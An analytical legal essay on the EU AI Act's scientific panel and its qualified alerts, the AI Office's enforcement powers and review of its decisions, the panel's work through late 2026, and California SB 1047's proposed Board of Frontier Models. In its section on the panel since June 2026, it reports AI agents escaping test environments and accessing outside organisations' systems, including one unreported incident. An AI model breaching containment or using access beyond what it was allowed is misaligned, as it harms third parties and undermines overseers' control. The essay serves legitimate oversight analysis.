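On a generous reading, members who start an alert can ask the Commission to make one of them the rapporteur. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68 of the Act, and the Commission may appoint a rapporteur for any of those tasks. Recital 163, part of the Act's explanatory text, also supports this reading. It describes the two grounds for an alert and then immediately calls for a mechanism to give the panel the information it needs. It would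 be strange if that mechanism were unavailable for alerts that members start themselves.

On a strict reading, the Commission has no duty to appoint a rapporteur for panel members, and it could keep them from asking for documents by leaving the post empty. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for assistance, but the regulation doesn't require the Commission to give reasons for declining to appoint the rapporteur who could make that request. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for the Commission to answer members who ask for a rapporteur, if the secretariat agreed to it.

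## What must the AI Office do with an alert, and who has the final say?

The AI Office must decide what to do about an alert, normally within two weeks, under Article 19 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025. It is free to do nothing, because Article 90 of the AI Act uses the word "may".

### What the AI Office must do

The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to take any measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which cover requests for information, model evaluations and corrective steps up to a recall. If it decides against all of these, it must close the alert. The regulation has no middle option, such as keeping the alert open to see whether a second experiment confirms the first.

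The two-week deadline covers only this decision. If the AI Office chooses to evaluate a model, no provision sets a date for finishing the evaluation or acting on the results.

The AI Office must inform the AI Board before launching a measure. The member states' representatives on the Board can object, but they can't stop the measure. The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation, but the Commission still makes the decision.

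Once the AI Office has decided to launch a measure, the panel's secretariat must consult the chair and appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on it. These three need not be the members who wrote the alert. The regulation doesn't settle whether they may read what the company sends, because its access rules apply only to requests for assistance. The Commission will probably show them some of this evidence, since their advice would be poor without it.

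The AI Office must inform the Board only when it launches a measure, so it can close an alert without telling the Board. Member states will therefore learn from the Office's regular reports if it refused to ask a company for documents, but may not hear that it closed an alert about the same company's model.

Stan counted 36 staff in the model-evaluation unit in July 2026. With that many people, the unit could read an alert and check its reasoning in two weeks, but it could hardly repeat a difficult experiment. In a doubtful case, the easiest way to avoid closing the alert is to request information, which is the mildest measure.

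Even a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which the AI Office may hold before requesting information, might be enough, though it is unclear whether this counts as a measure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission evaluates models and imposes fines, lists an invitation to such a dialogue among the steps that restart the time limit for a fine. This suggests that the Commission sees it as a formal step. If so, the AI Office could keep an alert open by arranging a dialogue with the provider.

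### When the two weeks begin

The two-week period starts only when the AI Office receives a complete alert, so the Office can postpone its deadline by asking for more information, which it may do at any time before it decides.

Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 February, so the AI Office has until 15 February. On 12 February the AI Office asks for the raw results of an experiment, and the panel sends them on 26 February. On the most natural reading, a new two-week period starts that day and ends on 12 March, 39 days after the alert. If the request had only paused the original two weeks, the AI Office would have had three days left.

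The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office can ask for information, but the information must help substantiate the alert, which should exclude irrelevant questions. Deliberate delay seems unlikely, since the AI Office can close an alert it dislikes. A small team that takes the alert seriously and needs more time has a better reason to ask a late question.

It is also unclear who should answer the AI Office's questions about an alert. The Office may put them to "the requesting member", a phrase that seems to come from the rules on requests for assistance, which a single rapporteur makes, whereas an alert comes from the whole panel. A reply from the members who drafted the alert may take a day, but one that the panel has to vote on could take weeks. The panel's rules of procedure could solve this by authorising the drafters to answer factual questions.

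The regulation does not provide for a missed deadline either. The alert would stay open, with no measure launched, until the AI Office decided or someone forced it to.

### Does the AI Office have to give reasons for closing an alert?

When the AI Office refuses a request for assistance, it must notify the panel and give its reasons. Article 19 doesn't expressly require it to do either when it closes an alert. Panel members would presumably find out through the secure interface for alerts, which must have a function for closing them.

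The reasons would help the panel decide what to do next. If the AI Office thought the evidence was too weak, members could look for more. If the Office was already investigating the model, they could work on something else.

Lawmakers could have added the duty in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They did not change Article 90 or the articles on designation, information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines for general-purpose models.

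The Omnibus did create a duty to give reasons when responding to a different kind of warning. A national market surveillance authority, which polices AI products in its own country, can now ask the AI Office to investigate certain AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that also developed the underlying model. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it won't. If it goes ahead, it must keep the authority informed of major developments and the outcome.

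| Request to the AI Office | Deadline for its answer | Express duty to give reasons for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert from the panel | Two weeks from the complete alert | No |
| Panel's request for assistance | Two weeks from the complete request | Yes |
| National authority's request for the panel's help | Two weeks from the complete request | Yes |
| National authority's request to investigate an AI system | Four months from receipt | Yes |

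The AI Office also has two weeks to refuse a request for assistance, and it must give reasons for refusing, so the short deadline for alerts doesn't explain the difference.

General EU law may fill the gap by requiring reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Article 19 of the implementing regulation calls the choice between launching a measure and closing the alert a "decision". The Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to exempt itself from a Treaty duty.

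The Commission could reply that closing an alert isn't a legal act in the relevant sense, because it doesn't change the provider's rights and duties and the panel never had a right to any particular measure. It could add that Article 41 protects people whose affairs the administration is handling, and an alert is about the provider's affairs. It could also point out that the regulation expressly requires reasons for two other kinds of refusal.

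The argument for giving reasons still seems stronger. A court cannot easily review a decision made without reasons, and the panel cannot advise the AI Office well if it doesn't know why its last warning failed. However, a few lines might satisfy a duty to give reasons, and the AI Office could keep them confidential.

### What the public would find out

The secretariat has no express duty to publish alerts. It must normally publish opinions, but that duty probably does not extend to alerts, because the draft regulation named opinions, recommendations and alerts separately. The publication rule is even less likely to cover a decision to close an alert, because it applies to the panel's activities and the AI Office makes that decision.

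Any EU citizen or resident could still request the documents from the Commission under the EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents. The Commission may refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an alert were closed and no investigation remained, the investigation ground would be weaker, but the commercial ground would often still apply.

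Panel members have a duty of confidentiality, so they cannot simply publish an alert after the AI Office has closed it. They could presumably still publish their own research on a model that anyone can use.

### Designating a model

The Commission does not need an alert to use any of its main powers over general-purpose models. An alert from the panel gives the AI Office evidence and a deadline for its decision.

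One possible response is to designate the model as having systemic risk. Its provider would then have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Under *Article 52* (European Commission edition), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met, or will meet, the condition on high-impact capabilities. The provider can argue in the notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk.

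The drafting on designation is also confusing. The Act allows designation after an alert on the concrete-risk ground but doesn't mention the classification ground, which is the more obvious reason to designate a model. Article 19 of the implementing regulation omits designation from the measures that keep an alert open. On a literal reading, the AI Office would have to close an alert as if it had taken no action if its only response was to designate the model. In practice, neither problem should stop the Commission from designating a model, because it can also do so on its own initiative.

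The public would probably learn of a designation, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it must protect confidential business information. The provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### Requesting information and testing the model

Under *Article 91* (European Commission edition), the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires providers to draw up, and further information needed to assess whether a provider has complied. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

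An alert may slightly broaden these requests. Article 90 lets the Commission use its powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter". That could include asking about a newly discovered danger even if nobody suspects the provider of breaking a rule.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. If a provider's answers to an information request are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model to check whether the provider has complied with the Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert", but only in models with systemic risk.

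This restriction matters for smaller models. Suppose the panel sends an alert about a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, because it gives usable help with attacks on power grids. The AI Office cannot immediately evaluate the model for systemic risk, which could delay an urgent case by weeks. The Commission would have to designate the model first, or request information and then evaluate the provider's compliance if the answers were insufficient.

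Once an evaluation begins, the 2026 regulation allows the European Commission to demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can include source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the servers that run the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track this access, so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators are testing.

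The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without the open call normally required of other experts. It must consider the members' contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider whose model is being evaluated may object to an evaluator, and the Commission may end the appointment if the provider clearly proves that the person doesn't meet the criteria.

Neither regulation forbids a member who voted for an alert from evaluating the same model. Such a member would know the evidence well, but the company could say that the member had already made up their mind. Choosing someone who had no part in drafting the alert would be safer, and with 60 members on the panel, the Commission should often be able to do so.

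### Restricting a model and fining its provider

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with its duties on matters such as documentation, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a provider that doesn't comply can be fined.

The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but oddly, the Act sets no such condition for a recall. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for one, since any measure must be "necessary and appropriate" and a recall could cost a company far more than a new safeguard.

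A case may also end in a settlement. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The panel does not vote on whether the offer is good enough, but the three members advising the Commission can give their opinion.

The 2026 regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the evidence, on first examination, points to an infringement. These measures therefore might not be available against a dangerous model whose provider has followed every rule.

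A provider might also contest the Commission's power to block a model temporarily. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that authorise detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings for fines. A court might have to decide whether those provisions also allow the Commission to give itself this power.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or access, or fails to comply with a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

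The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Investigative steps such as information requests restart that period, normally up to a limit of ten years, but alerts aren't on the list of those steps.

### The provider's rights

Providers have much stronger procedural rights than the panel. Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* shows that the Act borrows these rights from Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. That article requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and inform the company of its legal remedies. The authority must give the company at least ten working days to comment before it takes the measure, unless the matter is too urgent.

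Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, but not the scientific panel's internal documents or correspondence. The provider receives a redacted copy of every document the findings mention.

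It is unclear whether a provider could see the alert that started the case. The Commission might withhold it as the panel's correspondence. But if the preliminary findings cited the alert, the provider could demand a copy under the rule on documents mentioned in those findings. Panel members should therefore write every alert assuming the provider may eventually read it.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. If a complaint leads to proceedings for a fine, the European Commission must let the complainant comment before closing the proceedings. It doesn't have to let the panel comment, even if the case began with an alert.

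### Who can overrule the Commission?

The Commission has the final say on whether to act on an alert. National regulators cannot take over the case, because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, as the European Parliament and Council of the EU confirmed in the Omnibus. A national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement could still ask the AI Office to investigate the same company's chatbot, and would be entitled to reasons if the Office refused.

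Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* states that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review all Commission decisions under the Act, in accordance with the EU treaties. When a provider challenges a fine, the Court can cancel, reduce or increase it. In other cases, the EU courts review whether the decision was lawful, and they usually give the Commission some leeway on complex technical questions.

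The treaties restrict who may sue. A provider can usually challenge a binding decision addressed to it, such as a designation, but a person who wants the Commission to act against somebody else's model will find it much harder to sue. Officials are therefore more likely to be sued for acting on an alert than for closing it.

If the AI Office missed its deadline, the relevant remedy would be an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The applicant must first call on the Commission to act and give it two months to define its position. The Commission could end the dispute in that time by closing the alert. The applicant would then have to bring an action under Article 263 to annul that decision.

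The panel could probably bring neither action. It isn't an EU institution in the treaty sense, and neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation gives it legal personality. Individual members would also struggle. A private person can normally sue only over an act that is addressed to them or concerns them directly and individually, and closing an alert doesn't change a member's own legal position. Users and rival companies would face the same difficulty.

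Two older cases suggest how the courts might approach a private challenge. In *Star Fruit* (1989), a company wanted the Commission to bring proceedings against France, and the Court of Justice held that the Commission had discretion and that individuals could not force it to act. In *Automec* (1992), a competition case, the Court of First Instance accepted that the Commission could set priorities among cases, but required it to examine complaints carefully and give reasons for rejecting them.

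The word "may" in Article 90 gives the Commission discretion, as in *Star Fruit*, while Article 19 imposes a duty to evaluate an alert, which is closer to *Automec*. Competition complainants, however, have procedural rights that the AI Act doesn't give to panel members. A court that followed *Automec* might require a proper evaluation and reasons, but would be unlikely to order a particular measure.

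Member states are in the best position to sue. Like the European Parliament and the Council, they can challenge Commission decisions without showing that they are individually affected. A government could argue that the AI Office failed to evaluate an alert, gave no reasons or made an obvious error. If it won, the AI Office would have to consider the alert again and could still close it. But the government would first have to know about the alert, and the AI Office has no express duty to tell the AI Board when it closes one. Such a duty would make court review much more realistic.

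The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, is easier to reach. Any EU citizen or resident, including most panel members, can complain without being personally affected. The Ombudsman typically handles complaints about long delays and failures to give reasons, and could inspect the Commission's file and recommend that it explain itself. The recommendations aren't binding, and the Ombudsman would be unlikely to second-guess a scientific judgement about a model.

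The panel's quickest response to a closed alert may be to send another one. The implementing regulation doesn't limit the number of alerts about a model or require new evidence, although repeating the same text would probably achieve little. A second alert would again need a majority of all members, and the AI Office would have another two weeks to decide once the alert was complete.

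## How has the EU panel been used since June 2026?

By early December 2026, six months after the Commission appointed the scientific panel, no qualified alert had become public. The AI Office began its first enforcement work without one. It later used the panel as an adviser, mainly to help question OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments.

### From the appointment to the first requests

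The European Commission announced the appointments on 1 June and assigned the members to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission's own enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached outside organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's involved three organisations. Senior Commission officials said in response on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

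The AI Office first used its new powers in the last week of August, when it sent two sets of requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). One set went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitored its use after release, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and what they did with outside safety recommendations. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright, including the summaries of training data that many developers had not published.

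Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August. She said the Commission had not sent the security questions to some providers because it was already in close contact with them. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

Nothing public connects the panel with the August requests. The AI Office hardly needed a warning about incidents that the companies had already announced.

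More cases came to light in September. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Google model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. The Commission had also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required on an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models had left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

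The Commission maintained that it needed no new law, and a spokesperson said it had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU argued that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. Critics mostly complained about enforcement, and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) described criticism of its pace and resources. The panel can supply only technical expertise, but Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office also needed political backing and resources.

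### The special meeting on 9 October

The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The European Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: incidents in which developers lost control of models, the "monitorability" of models (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why), and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same).

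Virkkunen opened the meeting by describing the first requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the members' warnings concerned the industry as a whole. The members thought leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices remained inadequate. They worried that many incidents might go unreported and observed that more capable models tend to drift further from what their designers intended.

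The unreported incident in May gives some support to the second concern. But none of the three warnings could have been a qualified alert in that form, because none was about a particular model. General warnings are more useful for deciding what to ask companies.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. According to the European Commission, the companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment and say whether the EU was affected. They also had to explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

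Uuk, summarising a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This had come up at the October meeting, so the question may have come from the panel, though the AI Office could easily have thought of it too. The Commission's summary does not show which questions came from the panel.

In August the Commission had asked mostly about companies' general practices, but these questions were about what had gone wrong. Asking for every breach also addressed the members' concern about unreported incidents, because a company risks a fine if it omits an incident from its answer to a formal request, while it can fairly safely omit one from a voluntary disclosure.

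The AI Office must have sent the questions with the panel's input after 9 October and before 24 November, when Uuk wrote about them, but the exact date is unclear. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the incidents to October. However, when Virkkunen spoke in Dublin on 14 October, she described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects of the August requests. Some of the October coverage may concern those earlier requests.

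### The November meetings

In November the panel's leaders introduced it to the other bodies that advise on the Act. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës met the Advisory Forum on 16 November, and Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 November. The member states' representatives also discussed recent incidents and the automation of AI research at that meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Board could hear informally about closed alerts through such contacts, though the chair's duty of confidentiality would limit what it could learn.

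The panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first at which members met in person, although some joined online. The AI Office began with an update on its enforcement work. In the afternoon, members discussed the scope of the panel's initial work in these areas:

- methods for evaluating models
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and "socio-technical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI
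- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Apart from evaluation methods and the socio-technical risks, these are the risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models singles out. Developers can voluntarily sign the code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The panel's work could therefore help the AI Office judge whether the two companies are keeping their commitments.

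Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what to work on, unsurprisingly for 60 part-time experts who had never met in person as a group. The European Commission's page for the panel lists no opinions or recommendations, so its known output in this period is questions for two companies and advice given in meetings.

### Formal proceedings may come next

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's account of the report, people familiar with the matter said proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". It did not say whether the replies were complete or satisfactory.

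Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow up the requests with its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

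The AI Act's dates could make it harder for the Commission to impose fines. The duties on providers of models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, but the article on fines has applied only since 2 August 2026. Both companies' incidents were public by 31 July. A company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended before 2 August. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that a failure, such as a poor risk assessment, continued after that date.

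### Does the Act apply to a model that is still under test?

The companies may also have a more basic defence, because Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. According to Euronews, the incidents happened during testing, before the models had reached the EU market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, reads the Act narrowly. He told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as Bot Mutiny quotes him. Scannell thinks lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports this reading because it excludes unreleased research models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit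 Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market. Gori did not think there was a clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly, but its officials give two rather different explanations. One official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

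However, the Commission said in its statement to Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. On this view, a company could break the law through a careless risk assessment even if no model escaped. Bloomberg's sources seem to have reasoned similarly when they suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

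The Act gives the lifecycle argument some support. For instance, a provider's duty to notify the Commission of a model can arise before training ends. A duty to prevent loss of control would also have little point if it began only on release day. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Recital 97 supports this warning, since it exempts purely internal use of a company's own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

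The escape argument is harder to fit to the text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and an organisation whose systems an agent enters without permission is not a customer. Article 2 excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An agent's escape onto the internet does not easily fit that definition, because the company was trying to keep the test inside the laboratory.

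For a model that never reaches the market, Scannell's reading therefore seems closer to the wording, though a court might be reluctant to accept a gap where outsiders were harmed. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company later released the same model in the EU. It could then examine whether the risk assessment for the released model properly accounted for what happened in testing.

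On the narrow reading, panel members who learned of a dangerous model before its release could not send a valid alert until it was on the market. The lifecycle reading would let them send one while the company still had time to change its plans.

### Has the panel sent an alert?

No alert has been made public. Neither the Commission's accounts of the October and November meetings nor the press coverage of the incidents mentions one.

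The panel could still have sent an alert without the public knowing, since alerts and the decisions that close them can stay confidential and each member has signed a declaration of confidentiality. The public would be even less likely to hear about a draft alert that failed to win 31 votes. An alert could also have prompted the AI Office to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

It seems unlikely, though, that an alert prompted those requests. The European Commission publicly credited the panel with contributing questions to them, and would probably have mentioned an alert too unless confidentiality prevented it. The panel has most likely not used its power to issue alerts. The Commission could settle the question by publishing the number of alerts it receives each year, which would not identify any model or company.

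### Unnecessary or untested?

On one reading of these six months, the panel does not need alerts. The AI Office already knew about the incidents and could use its powers on its own initiative. The experts helped it through meetings and an exchange of questions, which did not require a majority of the panel to agree on a written case. Within about six weeks of the special meeting, two leading developers were legally required to answer questions that panel members had helped to write. An alert about the same incidents would have required the AI Office only to decide whether to take a measure, and it had already taken one.

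The other reading is that nothing has yet tested the alert power. The companies had announced the incidents themselves, newspapers had covered them widely, and the Commission was under pressure to show that its new powers worked. The panel and the AI Office appear to have agreed that the incidents deserved investigation. An alert is most useful when the AI Office has missed a danger or would rather not deal with it. Nobody outside the Commission and the panel knows whether 31 members would agree on a warning in such a case, or whether the AI Office would give reasons for closing the alert.

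The second reading fits the evidence better. Informal advice worked well for incidents that were already public, but the panel's members suspect that many others go unreported. A member who had heard about the incident in May, for example, might have wanted a way to make the AI Office look into it. Informal influence also depends on whether the AI Office keeps asking for advice.

Working closely with the AI Office could also make members less willing to send an alert. Those who helped write the questions may prefer to wait for the answers, and some may feel an alert would look like criticism of officials they work with. But they will also know more about what the AI Office is already investigating, so they can save alerts for models it has overlooked.

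The decision on formal proceedings may also be a weak test. If the Commission decides against opening proceedings, panel members who disagree could send an alert, but the AI Office could respond with another request for information. A better test would be an alert about a model that the AI Office is not investigating and whose developer has disclosed nothing.

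## What would SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models have decided?

The Board of Frontier Models would have approved or rejected state rules on which models the law covered, how auditors had to work and how developers should prevent disasters. A member who learned of a dangerous model could have told the Attorney General, as anyone could, but the bill gave the board no formal way to raise an alarm or stop the model.

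### How the board came about

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no board, but it would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Before training a model above the compute threshold, a developer would have had to determine whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. If it couldn't, the division's guidance would have been binding, and the developer would have had to write a safety protocol that met any further criteria the division set.

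The division would have had many other jobs, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of the bill (2024). These included reviewing developers' yearly certifications, publishing anonymised reports of safety incidents, accrediting outside organisations to certify developers, and advising the Attorney General on possible violations. The advisory role was a little like the EU panel's power to send alerts, but it belonged to state staff, and the Attorney General would have had no duty to respond.

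The board first appeared in June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed making outside audits compulsory. The division would have accredited the auditors and, from 2027, revised the compute thresholds. These powers would have let it decide which companies the law covered and how strictly the law applied to them, so the committee put a five-member board above the division and moved both bodies to the Government Operations Agency. Lawmakers created the board to keep a regulator fair and open to the public, which helps explain why the board never gained the power to warn about models.

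The committee's proposal also came closer than any later version to requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. From 2028, they would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using a model or making it available. By 3 July, lawmakers had replaced the certificate with a yearly audit and dropped the accreditation requirement.

Under the California Legislature's text of 3 July, the division would have worked under the board's "direct supervision". It would also have had to appoint an advisory committee to tell the Governor when an AI emergency might justify proclaiming a state of emergency. Experts on that committee could have formally advised the Governor, who would have been free to ignore them.

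Lawmakers removed the division, the emergency committee and the duty to advise the Attorney General in the August amendments. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that some stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The Government Operations Agency took over the division's three most important tasks, which were updating the compute thresholds, regulating auditors and issuing safety guidance.

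The board stayed in the bill and grew from five members to nine, but it lost most of its power. The final text gives it only the right to approve what the agency had written, although Calvin wrote that it would still "oversee" the agency's work under the bill.

### The nine seats

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. Under this last version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the board would have had these members from 1 January 2026:

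| Seats | Who would have held them | Who would have appointed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A member of the open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | A member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | An expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
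| 1 | An expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | Anyone, as the bill set no required background | Senate Rules Committee |

The weapons, safety and cybersecurity seats were new in August. They matched the harms the bill was meant to prevent much better than the earlier list, which had no seat for anyone who studied those harms.

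Members could not "seek or take instructions from another", a rule almost identical to the EU panel's. They also could not have a financial interest in any entity "subject to regulation by the board", which was stricter than the EU rule on shareholdings. The wording was odd, since the board would have approved rules without regulating any company itself, but it presumably referred to the developers and auditors that had to follow those rules. On that reading, the industry member could not have drawn a salary from a leading developer or held its stock. The seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller company or a former employee who had sold their shares.

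The rules on dismissal were much weaker. Every member would have served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. The Governor could therefore have dismissed five of the nine members at any time, for any reason, although the Senate would have had to confirm their replacements. The Governor also appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency and could have chosen the board's executive officer. A Governor who strongly wanted a rule would have controlled the agency that drafted it and could have dismissed most of the people voting on it. The EU panel's members are better protected against dismissal.

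SB 1047 set no quorum, required majority or deadline for the board's decisions. Five votes would probably have been enough, because California's Civil Code generally lets a majority exercise a power that a law gives jointly to three or more officials.

### What the board could approve or refuse

The agency had to issue each of these, subject to the board's approval, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that:

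- regulations updating two compute thresholds, one for newly trained models and one for models that a developer makes by fine-tuning (further training) an existing covered model
- binding requirements for the yearly audits
- guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm, which could include more specific requirements under the developers' legal duties

The bill's official summary mentions approval only for the regulations, but the operative clause covers "regulations and guidance". If Newsom had signed the bill, the first deadline would now be less than a month away.

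The bill set no criteria for the board's approval and no procedure for overriding a refusal. The agency had to consider the scientific literature and comments from industry and academia, among other things, and its audit rules and guidance had to be consistent with federal guidance. Board members would presumably have judged the agency's drafts against the same requirements.

By refusing to approve a rule, the board could have left the law either stricter or looser than the agency wanted. The original compute threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one. If the board had refused a proposal to lower it to 5 × 10^25, models between the two figures would have stayed outside the law. Refusing an increase to 10^27 would have kept more models under the law.

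If the board had rejected the audit rules, audits would have gone ahead under the bill's general requirement to follow auditors' best practices. Without approved guidance, developers would still have had to take reasonable care, but they would have known less about what the state expected.

The board could not have written its own rules. Five members who thought the threshold was too high could have blocked every increase, but they could not have forced the agency to propose a reduction. They might have bargained for one, since the agency would have needed five votes and so had reason to ask members what they would accept.

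### Why a lower threshold might have changed nothing

The agency could change the compute figures, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million cost test, as the Assembly committee had pointed out. The bill itself adjusted that amount for inflation.

Suppose the agency's compute threshold is T operations and the market price of computing is p dollars per operation. A newly trained model is covered only if its training used more operations than the larger of T and $100 million ÷ p.

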